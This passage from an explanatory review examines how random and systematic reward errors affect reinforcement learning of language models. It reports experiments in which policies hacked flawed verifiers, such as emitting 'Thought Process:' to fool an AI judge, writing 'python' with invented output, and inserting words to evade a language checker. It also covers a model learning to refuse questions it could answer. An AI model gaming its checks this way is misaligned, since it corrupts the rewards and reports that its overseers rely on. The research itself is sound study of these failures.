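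Random numbers in the answer key did more damage, even though they should rarely match a response and so rarely cause an update. When Zhu and Kang used random integers from 1 to 1,000, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. One possible reason is that a single accidental match in a group of 16 responses receives an advantage of 3.87, so the few updates are large and nearly always reinforce a wrong answer.

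Human errors were similarly harmful. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions with matching database queries, and corrected mistakes in 372. Five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

Gupta and Joshi attribute the difference between these findings and the more favorable ones to the type of noise. This explains why wrong keys do harm even at low rates, but not how much. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also replaced correct answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer. In most settings, results stayed close to those with a clean key when up to 30% of the answers were wrong, and Qwen models still improved on math and science at 70%. The disagreement is partly about what counts as tolerance, since a loss of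 one or two points could pass as "close".

Zhu and Kang's results also don't refute the experiments with random flips, which Zhu and Kang did not repeat. They object that real checkers are usually deterministic programs, which make the same error whenever they get the same input. That limits where the tolerance for random noise applies, but 3.8 points remains a fair estimate of how much 40% random flips reduce performance in Lv and colleagues' setup.

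### Why random rewards can improve a model

Shao and colleagues also reported in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with completely random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. As Gupta and Joshi note, Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent competition. Random rewards have J = 0, so the theory predicts no systematic improvement.

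Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping. With a typical limit of 20%, an update can raise a word's probability from 0.01 to at most 0.012. A word with a probability of 0.9 never reaches the limit, which would be 1.08, because probabilities can't exceed 1. Clipping can therefore favor what the model already tends to do, even when the rewards carry no information. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to reason in the style of computer code, which happens to work well on these problems.

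Others suspect contamination, meaning the model had already seen the test problems. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both explanations. It finds the effect of clipping too small to explain the gains and reports improvements in models outside the Qwen family. It attributes the gains to the strength of the model. A more accurate model produces fewer wrong responses, so random rewards reinforce fewer of them by chance.

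Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, show that this is incomplete as well. They compared two versions of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of general pretraining and one from shortly after its developers switched to more selective training data. Both learned from the same stored responses with the same random rewards, and the researchers tested both on synthetic arithmetic problems. When the later version had written the responses, it gained an average of 13.7 points over 16 runs, while the earlier one gained 2.9. Since the rewards were identical, the difference must lie in the models. Because the problems were synthetic, contamination is also unlikely to explain the whole effect.

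The runs varied widely. With responses written by the earlier version, the later one improved from 13.5% to 80% in its best run but gained only 4.5 points on average. Random rewards may push a model in arbitrary directions, some of which lead a capable model to a much better way of answering.

None of these explanations involves learning from a noisy signal, because a random reward contains no signal. The result is weak evidence that training tolerates noise, but it does show that some models can improve on some benchmarks for reasons unrelated to correctness. Experiments on noise therefore need to compare noisy rewards with random or format-only rewards, as well as with clean ones.

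### What decides the cost

The number of training steps matters because noise slows learning. Some of Plesner and colleagues' runs kept improving after the evaluations used in their comparison. Once a clean run has leveled off, a noisy run can catch up with more training, unless a KL penalty prevents it.

Models differ greatly in how much noise they tolerate, but the model family does not reliably predict a model's tolerance. Qwen models tolerated noise better than Llama models in Lv and colleagues' experiments, while in *Noise-corrected GRPO* Qwen3-4B lost 27.4 points under conditions in which Llama-3.2-3B lost only 0.2. Unstable training without noise may be a better warning sign. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B fell from a peak of 0.658 to 0.505 by the end of training even with clean rewards. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* found that models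 whose training reward levels off quickly are less robust. Llama fitted wrong labels almost as fast as correct ones, which suggests that it was memorizing answers.

How errors are distributed within a group also matters for real checkers. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's failures on eight responses to the same prompt, though part of it may reflect the prompt's difficulty. Plesner and colleagues' experiment reversed the rewards of whole groups, but a real checker's failures seldom do that. If a checker rejects every correct response to a prompt, the whole group gets a reward of 0 and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. If it rejects only some of them, GRPO discourages the rejected ones.

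The choice of algorithm can reduce the effect of random flips, as the clipping test suggests, but it helps less against a wrong answer key. Zhu and Kang tested five variants of GRPO with half of the answers in the key wrong, including one variant that corrects for known error rates. None beat ordinary GRPO by more than two points on all benchmarks, and all remained 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on the correct key.

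## Why does optimization exploit a consistent bias?

Training makes a feature more common whenever responses with it earn more reward than the rest, whether because they are better or because of a scoring error. A consistent error pushes the policy the same way at every update, so its effects add up, while random errors largely cancel. How far the policy moves depends on the size of the error, the length of training and the strength of any KL penalty.

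### How a feature spreads

Consider an idealized update that changes the probability of each response in proportion to how far its reward r(y) lies above or below the policy's average reward r̄:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) = \pi(y)\,\big[1 + \alpha\,(r(y) - \bar r)\big]$$

Let f(y) be 1 if a response has some feature, such as being long, and 0 if it does not. The share of responses with the feature is F = Σ π(y) f(y), and one update changes it by

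$$\Delta F = \alpha \sum_y \pi(y)\,f(y)\,(r(y)-\bar r) = \alpha\,\mathrm{Cov}(f, r)$$

The feature spreads at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward, times the learning rate α. The Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, has the same form.

The observed reward is the sum of the true reward, the systematic error and the random error, so the covariance also has three parts:

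$$\mathrm{Cov}(f,\tilde r) = \mathrm{Cov}(f,r^*) + \mathrm{Cov}(f,b) + \mathrm{Cov}(f,\eta)$$

The last part is zero for every feature, because a fresh random error does not depend on the response. In a single batch, some features will coincide by chance with scores raised by random error, but in the next batch they will be different features. The middle part is zero only for features unrelated to the bias.

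For a feature that is either present or absent, the covariance equals F(1 − F) times the gap in average reward between responses with and without the feature. In the earlier example of four equally likely responses, the long ones have an average true reward of 6.0 and the short ones 6.5. The covariance of length with the true reward is therefore 0.25 × (−0.5) = −0.125, so long responses should become rarer. They do become rarer, on average, under the erratic rater. Under the length-loving rater, the gap is +0.5 and the covariance is +0.125, so long responses become more common as fast as they should have become rarer.

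In practice, GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which rescales the covariance. A neural network also can't adjust the probability of each response separately, so reinforcing one long response makes similar ones more likely. Rad and colleagues' law of motion follows the ordinary gradient of a single parameter, so it has p²(1 − p)² where this one would have p(1 − p), but the reward gap determines the direction of change in both.

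### Small pushes that add up

Dividing ΔF by F(1 − F) gives the approximate change in the feature's log-odds, which is α times the reward gap. If a feature's only advantage is an undeserved bonus δ, its log-odds rise by αδ at each update. Suppose that noise also pushes the log-odds up or down at random, by a typical amount ασ. After T updates the bias has contributed αδT. Independent random pushes partly cancel, so their typical total is only ασ√T. The two are equal when

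$$\delta T = \sigma\sqrt{T} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad T = (\sigma/\delta)^2$$

With a bias of 0.01 and noise of 1 per update, this happens at 10,000 updates. The totals below are in units of the learning rate.

| Updates | Total from bias | Typical total from noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

Lowering the learning rate does not change how many updates it takes for the accumulated bias to equal the accumulated noise, because it shrinks both equally. Averaging over larger batches, the standard remedy for noise, reduces that number because it shrinks the noise but not the bias. If each update averages a hundred times as many scores, the noise per update falls from 1 to 0.1 while the bias stays at 0.01, so the two totals are equal after 100 updates instead of 10,000.

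The same arithmetic explains why an audit can miss a bias that training exploits. Someone who checks 200 scores, each with a random error of 1, can estimate the average error only to within about 0.07, which is too imprecise to detect a bias of 0.01. With a million scores, the estimate is accurate to within 0.001.

A bias can outweigh the noise before it has changed the policy much. With a learning rate of 0.01, this bias alone would take about 46,000 updates to raise a feature from 1% of responses to 50%.

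### Where a KL penalty stops it

Without a penalty, nothing stops the feature from spreading until nearly every response has it. With one, training maximizes the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy π₀. Setting the derivative with respect to each response's probability to zero, with a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to one, gives

$$r(y) - \beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right] - \lambda = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

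At the optimum, each response's probability is its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Zero-mean noise that is redrawn each time a response is scored drops out, because the objective contains only the expected reward. A systematic error changes the expected reward, so it stays in the exponent.

Suppose 1% of the starting policy's responses have a certain style and are as good as the others, but the judge scores them 0.5 too high. Optimization then multiplies the odds of that style by exp(0.5/β).

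| β | Factor on the odds | Share of responses with the style |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.05 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

Halving β squares the factor, so a modest reduction in the penalty can turn a rare style into the usual one. The penalty is small because the starting policy already uses the style. If the policy moves entirely to responses that make up 1% of the starting distribution, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6. At β = 0.05, the penalty is then 0.23, less than half the undeserved bonus.

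### Why the same bias barely affects a ranking

Suppose a developer uses this judge to compare two finished models. The first uses the style in 1% of its responses, and the second uses it in 3%. The bias adds 0.005 to the first model's average score and 0.015 to the second's. If the first model is truly better by 0.05, the judge still ranks it first.

The judge would also pass a check against trusted scores. If true scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 and are unrelated to the style, the judge's scores for the starting policy correlate with them at 0.99. When the judge is used to rank models, the bias shifts the gap between two models' average scores by the bonus times the small difference in how often they use the style. Training against the judge raises how often the policy uses the style, and at β = 0.05 the bias inflates the average score by almost the full bonus of 0.5.

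Repeating the check after training might not help. If the true scores follow a bell curve, the correlation falls to 0.77 when 60% of responses have the style, but it is back at 0.99 when 99.6% do. By then nearly every response gets the bonus, and adding the same amount to every score does not change a correlation.

When a harmless style takes over, it inflates the score without lowering quality. Quality falls when the style comes with worse responses. If styled responses are truly worse by 0.2 and the judge adds 0.7 to their score, the net advantage is again 0.5 and the style spreads just as far. At β = 0.1, the policy then loses about 0.12 of true reward per response. Far larger losses are possible when the bonus is big enough to offset a complete failure. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a reward for one keyword cut accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%.

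### How much damage a few errors can do

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that reward errors in just two states, or situations the agent can be in, can make it miss nearly all the true reward it could have collected. Their agent moves between states and collects a reward between 0 and 1 in each. In a corrupt state, the observed reward differs from the true one by the same amount on every visit. They measure regret, which is the true reward the agent misses compared with an agent that knows the true rewards.

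Without any limit on corruption, no agent can do well, because every set of observations fits both a reward function and its opposite. Everitt and colleagues therefore simplified the problem with three assumptions. The agent can reach every state and stay in any state it chooses. At least half of the states have a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least 90% have 0.1 or more, and so on. Only a limited number of states are corrupt.

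Even so, if two of n states can be corrupt, there are environments in which the average regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n. For example, suppose the true rewards of 100 states run from 0.01 to 1.00 in equal steps, and errors swap the observed rewards of the best and worst states but leave the other 98 correct. After exploring, an agent that maximizes observed reward settles in the worst state, where it gets a true reward of 0.01 per step, for a regret of 0.99.

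An agent that knows rewards may be corrupted, and treats observed rewards only as evidence of the true ones, can do just as badly. After visiting every state, it will usually prefer one of them, but its observations are consistent with an environment in which that state is the worst. Further visits give it no new information.

Wang and colleagues found that an agent can learn the best policy from randomly flipped rewards. They note that this does not contradict the claim that optimization exploits a consistent bias. The reward errors in their setting are drawn anew each time, with the same probabilities in every state, so the agent can learn the true rewards from repeated visits.

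The theorem covers the worst case, so it shows that such environments exist but not how common they are. It assumes that an agent can stay in any state it chooses. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this rarely holds in practice, though a language model that can keep giving the same kind of response comes close. An agent that tries every state and settles on the one with the highest score will find an inflated reward wherever it is, even if no adversary placed it there.

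Optimizing less hard helps. Everitt and colleagues analyze a quantilizing agent, which picks at random among all states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. With 2,000 states, two of them corrupt, and a threshold of about 0.97, at least 63 states pass, and at most two of those are corrupt. The quantilizing agent's regret is then at most about 0.06, while the maximizing agent's could be 0.9995.

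The KL penalty also spreads a policy over many responses, but it sets no fixed limit on how much more likely a response can become. It reweights responses exponentially by reward, so a larger bonus for a style always increases that style's share. By contrast, sampling from the top 10% of the starting policy's responses can raise a style's share at most tenfold, for example from 1% to 10%, however large the bonus.

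The other remedy is to give the agent better information. Suppose the agent can observe each state's reward from elsewhere, and corruption depends on where the agent is when it observes. If at most q observation points are corrupt, more than 2q points are enough to identify the true reward, because the correct readings always form a majority. An agent that learns about a state only by visiting it has just one observation point for that state.

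### Do learners model the errors of human raters?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, applies the argument to human raters. He writes that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best predictor of their ratings must also predict these errors and will give high scores to whatever causes them. He concludes that perfectly learning and perfectly maximizing such ratings would kill the raters.

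A reward model learns regular errors because their pattern carries over to new responses. Suppose a style earns an undeserved bonus of 0.5 points and appears in 1% of responses, and single ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point. About 1,600 ratings would include 16 styled responses, and their average would have a standard error of 0.25, which is small enough for the bonus to stand out. A reward model that includes the bonus then predicts new ratings better than one that leaves it out. The model would have to memorize patternless errors one by one, and they would not help it predict other ratings.

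Zack M. Davis raises an objection in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI. The optimist finds the argument plausible as philosophy but can't reconcile it with experiments in which neural networks learned well from mostly wrong labels. If that robustness carries over to biased ratings, they should make an AI slightly worse rather than deadly.

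In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained image classifiers after adding large numbers of randomly labeled examples. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network still reached 91% accuracy with 100 random labels for every clean one. They explain that the random labels roughly cancel within a batch, much as independent reward flips do.

The networks also tolerated a consistent bias up to a point, so it is too strong to reply to Davis that these errors had no consistent direction. Rolnick and colleagues also tested labels skewed toward particular wrong digits, with 20 noisy labels for every clean one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was about as frequent as the right one.

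In the digit experiments by Rolnick and colleagues, the right label was the most common one for every digit, and the errors depended only on the digit, not on the individual image. No property of an image, such as thick strokes, made a wrong label more likely than the right one. Yudkowsky's claim is about properties that do make the wrong answer more likely. If most raters prefer a confident falsehood to a hedged truth, more ratings only make the learner more certain of the wrong answer. Rolnick and colleagues did not test noise beyond the point where a wrong label becomes as common as the right one.

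The experiments also measure success differently from reward training. A classifier outputs the most likely label, so a bias does no harm if the majority label for each input is still correct. But a policy's expected reward rises with any increase in its chance of approval, even if that chance stays below 50%. Suppose raters accept 90% of right answers, 5% of plainly wrong ones and 45% of persuasive wrong ones. A classifier trained to predict the majority verdict would label every answer correctly. But a policy that can solve only 30% of the problems could nearly double its average reward, from 0.305 to 0.585, by making its wrong answers persuasive instead of plainly wrong. Using the majority verdict as the reward would remove this incentive, but only where the majority is right.

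The test images were also fixed in advance. Nobody searched for images the network would misread, whereas a policy in training keeps moving toward responses that score well. Rolnick and colleagues stress that their results apply to non-adversarial noise.

### From a learned bias to a disaster

None of this establishes Yudkowsky's conclusion. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue about this item on the list, begins with the question of why a slightly wrong reward model should be catastrophic. Its answer is that an approximation is harmless if it is roughly right everywhere, but that human ratings are wildly wrong in some regions.

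The first half of that answer has a short proof. Suppose the judge's error never exceeds c in either direction. Let y\* be the truly best response and ŷ the one with the highest score. Then

$$r^*(\hat y) \;\ge\; \tilde r(\hat y) - c \;\ge\; \tilde r(y^*) - c \;\ge\; r^*(y^*) - 2c$$

If the reward signal is never off by more than c, even unlimited optimization loses at most 2c of true reward. A small bias can therefore determine the style of almost every response while reducing true reward only slightly. Large losses require a large error somewhere the policy can reach. Everitt and colleagues considered assuming such a bound but rejected it because all of their motivating examples violate it. In one, an agent in a boat-racing game collected a high score by circling in a lagoon while losing every race.

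The second half is an empirical claim, which the dialogue supports with everyday examples, such as a theme park visitor who remembers the rides and forgets most of the queuing. These examples show that people misjudge their own experience, but they are weak evidence about ratings of AI responses, where researchers can measure the errors directly.

Yudkowsky's argument also assumes perfect learning and perfect maximization, but the effect of a bias depends heavily on how strong the optimization is. In the calculations above, responses that earn the bonus make up 99.6% of the output at β = 0.05 and 2.7% at β = 0.5. Davis's optimist is right that limited optimization can keep a bias small. But the same limits also hold back real improvement, so a developer who relaxes them to get a better model also lets the bias have a larger effect.

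## What happens in experiments when a verifier's errors are systematic?

When a verifier consistently rejects some right answers, training usually takes longer, but the model often ends up about as accurate as it would have been anyway. If the verifier consistently accepts some wrong answers, accuracy often levels off too low and sometimes falls almost to zero. The error rate at the start of training does not reliably predict which of these will happen. Rejecting right answers can also do lasting harm if the rejections fall mostly on one kind of question, because the model may stop answering such questions.

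### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

Egashira and colleagues studied systematic errors in a task whose answers are easy to check exactly. The models had to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using 64 new problems per step and four responses to each. They scored every response exactly and then changed some scores according to a fixed rule, so they could track the true reward and both error rates throughout training.

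Besides random flips, they tested four kinds of systematic error:

- The format rule rejects right answers that contain the LaTeX marker for a displayed formula. A second version rejects right answers that lack it.
- The language rule rejects right answers written in English.
- The tolerance rule accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one, within either 10% or 100% of its value.
- The keyword rule accepts every response that contains a certain word, either "Certainly" or "python".

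Real checkers have similar flaws. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes a mathematics checker whose tolerance is a fixed fraction of the reference answer, so it accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or more.

The table shows how often the trained models solved 500 new problems on the first attempt.

| Verifier error during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
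|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random, 20% false positives | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Random, 50% false positives | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random, 20% false negatives | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Random, 50% false negatives | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers with the formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects answers without the formula marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
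| Accepts answers within 100% | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Accepts "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors lowered Qwen's accuracy by at most 3.4 points, and the format rules lowered it by about half a point. Egashira and colleagues call this a delay, because training reaches a similar accuracy later. The term fits OLMo less well, because OLMo finished 13.5 points below clean training when the verifier rejected half of its right answers at random, and 8.9 points below when the verifier rejected answers without the formula marker. More training might have closed these gaps.

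Systematic false positives did far more damage. The tolerance rules and "Certainly" lowered scores by 16 to 43 points, and "python" eliminated nearly all of both models' ability. The same pattern of delay, plateau and collapse appeared with three random seeds, with two other training algorithms and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

The plateaus occur because the reward stops distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Under the tolerance rule, the false positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. From then on, all four responses in almost every group received a reward of 1, so all advantages were zero and the policy stopped learning. "Certainly" had a similar effect because the models learned to open with the word and then solve the problem as before. They still had most of the ability that clean training would have strengthened. Given 16 attempts per problem, the Qwen model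 trained with "Certainly" solved 90.0% of the problems at least once, compared with 91.0% after clean training.

With "python", the models learned to use the word and also began to write Python code followed by an invented output. For the sum above, which equals 79.637, one response gave −33.0534. Even with 16 attempts, the Qwen model solved only 4.0% of the problems.

### What separates a plateau from a collapse

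"Certainly" goes with ordinary, mostly correct solutions, while "python" goes with a way of answering that fails. To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger t. It is the average advantage A\*, computed from the true rewards, of the responses that contain the trigger:

$$C(t) = \mathbb{E}\big[A^* \mid \text{response contains } t\big]$$

Suppose every group of four contains one right response, with an advantage of 1.73, and three wrong ones, with −0.58 each. The trigger's conditional advantage is +0.35 if four in ten responses with the trigger are right, and −0.35 if only one in ten is. A trigger unrelated to correctness has a conditional advantage of zero.

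The measure has a simple connection to the covariance that governs how fast a feature spreads. If the feature f is the trigger and F its frequency, then, since advantages average to zero,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(f, A^*) = F\,C(t)$$

Frequency times conditional advantage therefore gives the initial rate at which a perfect verifier would make the trigger more or less common.

To test the idea, the researchers sampled 9,216 responses from the untrained OLMo model and looked for three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They then trained 51 models, each with a different phrase as the trigger for false positives. These four runs show the main outcomes:

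| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward | Learned behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 | Uses the phrase in otherwise normal solutions |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 | Uses the phrase in otherwise normal solutions |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | Solves problems without the phrase |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | Repeats the prompt instead of answering |

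Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus even when they were fairly rare, because they spread along with correct solutions. Once nearly every response contained such a phrase, almost all of them earned the reward. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused a collapse if they were common at the start, but had little effect if they were rare.

The last result may depend on whether the model learns to answer correctly before it learns to use the trigger. Every right answer earns a reward of 1, and so does every response with the trigger. About 16% of the untrained model's responses were right, compared with 5.9% that contained "let me verify" and 12.8% that contained "reason step by". If right answers become the norm first, the trigger no longer brings any extra reward.

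The initial false positive rate alone would not have distinguished these cases. "To the result" and "reason step by" were about equally common, yet the model trained with the first trigger solved most problems, while the model trained with the second solved almost none. The experiment covered only a narrow range of frequencies, so it does not show what happens with triggers that appear in one response in a thousand. Which flaws a policy finds also depends on the model. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B never wrote "python" during training, and it learned as if the verifier had no flaw.

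Collapse also requires the false reward to be reliable. When "python" earned the false reward only 80% of the time, neither model collapsed completely, and Qwen recovered after falling in the first hundred steps. At 50%, the models did not exploit the flaw. This makes sense because a wrong answer with "python" then earned 0.5 on average, which is more than a typical response earned at the start but only half as much as a correct answer.

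### Why a smaller error region can do more harm

The tolerance rule accepts answers on both sides of the correct answer. Egashira and colleagues also tested one rule that accepted only answers above it and another that accepted only those below. Each covered half of the original range, so the verifier made fewer errors at the start, but the final training results were worse than with the full range, especially for OLMo.

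They suggest this happens because a one-sided range pushes the policy away from the right answer. Suppose a model's estimates scatter around its target with a standard deviation of 3%. If the verifier accepts everything within 10% of the right answer, aiming at the right answer earns a reward 99.9% of the time, and no other target does better. If the verifier accepts only answers from 0% to 10% too high, aiming at the right answer earns a reward about 50% of the time, while aiming 5% too high earns one 90% of the time.

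The two-sided rule thus stops rewarding precision, while the one-sided rule rewards a particular mistake. The one-sided rule would have looked better in an audit that counted wrongly accepted answers before training. Occasionally using an exact verifier during training can limit such damage, though it works less well against a collapse.

### Getting round a checker that rejects English

The language rule had a false negative rate of nearly 100% at the start because both models normally answered in English, but this only delayed learning. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that made the language-detection program misclassify its responses.

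A verifier that makes only false negatives never rewards a wrong answer. The policy can change its format or language to avoid having correct answers rejected, but it must still answer correctly to earn reward, which isn't true when the verifier makes false positives. If the policy can't avoid the false negatives, as when a verifier rejects every answer in some subject, it gets no useful signal there, and its performance in that subject can at best stay the same.

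Avoiding one verifier error can also protect a model from another. When the researchers combined the language rule with false positives for "Certainly", Qwen's Chinese answers did not contain the word, so its training was only delayed. OLMo, which had kept writing English words, collapsed completely.

### Flaws that nobody planted

The arithmetic experiments used simple rules designed to be exploitable, but AI judges have similar flaws that are unintended. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found one when a training run went wrong, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The judge was given the question, the response and a reference answer, and had to decide whether the response matched the reference.

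During the run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). When the trained model was given 5,000 other questions, 94.26% of its responses consisted only of the words "Thought Process:", and another 3% were "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these empty responses as correct.

An ordinary check would not have revealed the problem. On 500 normal responses, the judge agreed well with a panel of five people, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). But those responses were real attempts at an answer. When Zhao and colleagues submitted only "Thought process:", the same judge accepted it on 67% to 91% of the questions, depending on the dataset.

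The run's KL penalty had a weight of only 0.01. Even if the starting policy had produced this response once in a million attempts, switching to it entirely would have incurred a KL penalty of about 0.01 × ln 1,000,000 ≈ 0.14, far less than the reward of about 0.9.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges sometimes solve the question themselves and compare their own answer, instead of the response, with the reference. Consistent with this, removing the question from the judge's prompt cut the average false positive rate for ten such empty responses from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K. The rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of broader reasoning questions, so this behavior cannot fully explain the false positives.

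Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, repeated training with ten seeds on each of two sets of math problems, MATH and GSM8K. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct as the policy and Qwen3-30B as the judge, and did not show the policy any text that would fool the judge. Five of the ten runs collapsed on MATH and three of the ten on GSM8K. Across these runs, 88% of the wrongly rewarded responses were empty. Gupta and Joshi report that the MATH runs had mostly settled on empty responses within about 170 steps.

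"Collapse" here means that at least 200 of the 8,000 responses in a run (2.5%) were false positives, a much lower threshold than the near-total failure in the "python" runs. The average was 655 false positives, but the number varied widely between runs. The judge and the problems were the same every time, so whether a policy found the flaw depended partly on chance.

The judge's weakness was nevertheless the cause. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the judge to reject short strings that an automated search had found to fool it. It then also accepted far fewer empty responses, which the policies had learned to exploit without such a search. Across the twenty runs, the number wrongly accepted fell from 11,594 to 74. The average number of false positives on MATH fell to 42, and none of the ten runs on either dataset collapsed. A larger policy, with 7 billion parameters, exploited the original judge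 less, and the judge made between 96 and 191 false positives in three runs. A different verifier had another flaw, which led to collapse in all five runs. When a solution broke off before the answer, this verifier made up an answer and accepted it.

### A few hundred skewed preferences

Reward models can acquire a bias from very little data. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) studied formatting such as bold text and lists. They first removed every example that contained the format in question, which left about 71,600 pairs of responses. They then added a small number of pairs in which the preferred response had the format and the other was the same text without it.

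Each reward model was then tested for the resulting bias on 200 new pairs in which the two versions differed only in format. An unbiased model should rank the formatted version higher about half the time.

| Share of biased examples added | Preference for bold text | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

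A share of 0.7% is about 500 pairs, and 0.14% is about 100. So few examples were probably enough because the rest of the data contained no information about the format, and the format was the only thing that could explain the preference within each added pair.

Optimizing against the biased reward model favored the biased formats, both with best-of-n sampling, which draws several responses and keeps the one with the highest score, and with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse responses. The effect was stronger when DPO ran in rounds, with the reward model scoring new responses from the updated policy each time. After one round with 20,000 prompts, the policy was about as biased as one trained on 60,000 prompts in a single pass, and later rounds increased the bias further. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) also produced more bias than single-pass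 DPO.

Some of these policies learned from reward models trained on a slightly larger share of biased data, up to 2.1% in total. But even the reward model trained without any added pairs made bold text and lists more common in the policy's responses, so removing the formatted examples had not removed the preference. The experiment measured how often the policy used these formats, not whether its answers became worse. It is therefore evidence that a small skew in preference data spreads to the policy, but not that the skew causes a collapse.

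### How the evidence fits together

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the structure of an error determines the kind of outcome, while its rate determines how severe that outcome is. Other studies in the survey show the same delays, plateaus and collapses as the arithmetic experiments. In the survey, systematic errors that the policy cannot trigger reduce accuracy gradually or have a limited effect.

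Incomplete tests for programming problems can contain errors that the policy cannot trigger. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, such tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.20. The wrongly accepted programs did not become more common over 800 steps, apparently because the policy found no general way to produce them.

The evidence covers a narrow range of conditions. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Egashira and colleagues drew the distinction between random and systematic errors, and their controlled experiments are also the clearest test of it. The observations from real AI judges support it, but each involves only a few combinations of policy and judge.

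### When false negatives spread

The survey treats false negatives as the milder error, but still a harmful one. It cites an experiment in which repairing a rule-based checker's false negatives raised final accuracy from 51.82% to 54.46%. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) found a much larger effect when an AI judge's false negatives fell on one kind of question.

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. Language models acted as judges by estimating the probability that an answer was correct. At the usual threshold of 0.5, one judge accepted so many wrong answers that the trained models never learned to abstain. The researchers then made that judge stricter, until it accepted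 only 35% of the untrained model's answers.

The 750 training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states. Llama answered 12 of these correctly, but the strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 answers. The judge gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic, which was below the threshold of about 98%. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 former-state capitals it had known, although none of these questions had appeared in training. It still answered nearly all questions about the capitals of present-day states.

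Strictness alone explains only part of this. When the researchers used the answer key but added random rejections, so that Llama abstained equally often overall, it refused 50% of the former-state capitals. To isolate the effect of the 12 answers, they then set those verdicts by hand and changed nothing else. With a grader that accepted as many answers as the answer key did, Llama refused 5% of the former-state capitals if all 12 answers earned the reward, and 90% of them if none did. With a stricter grader, rejecting four of the 12 answers raised the refusal rate from 31% to 85%.

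The rewards may explain why four rejections were enough. If the grader also rejected the five wrong answers, only 8 of 17 attempts to name a former state's capital earned the reward. Answering then earned 0.47 on average, slightly less than the 0.5 for "I don't know". If the grader had accepted the four correct answers it rejected, the average would have been 0.71.

When Yue and Vance prevented the model from answering "I don't know", it gave the right answer for 94% of the capitals it had refused to name, so it had retained the knowledge.

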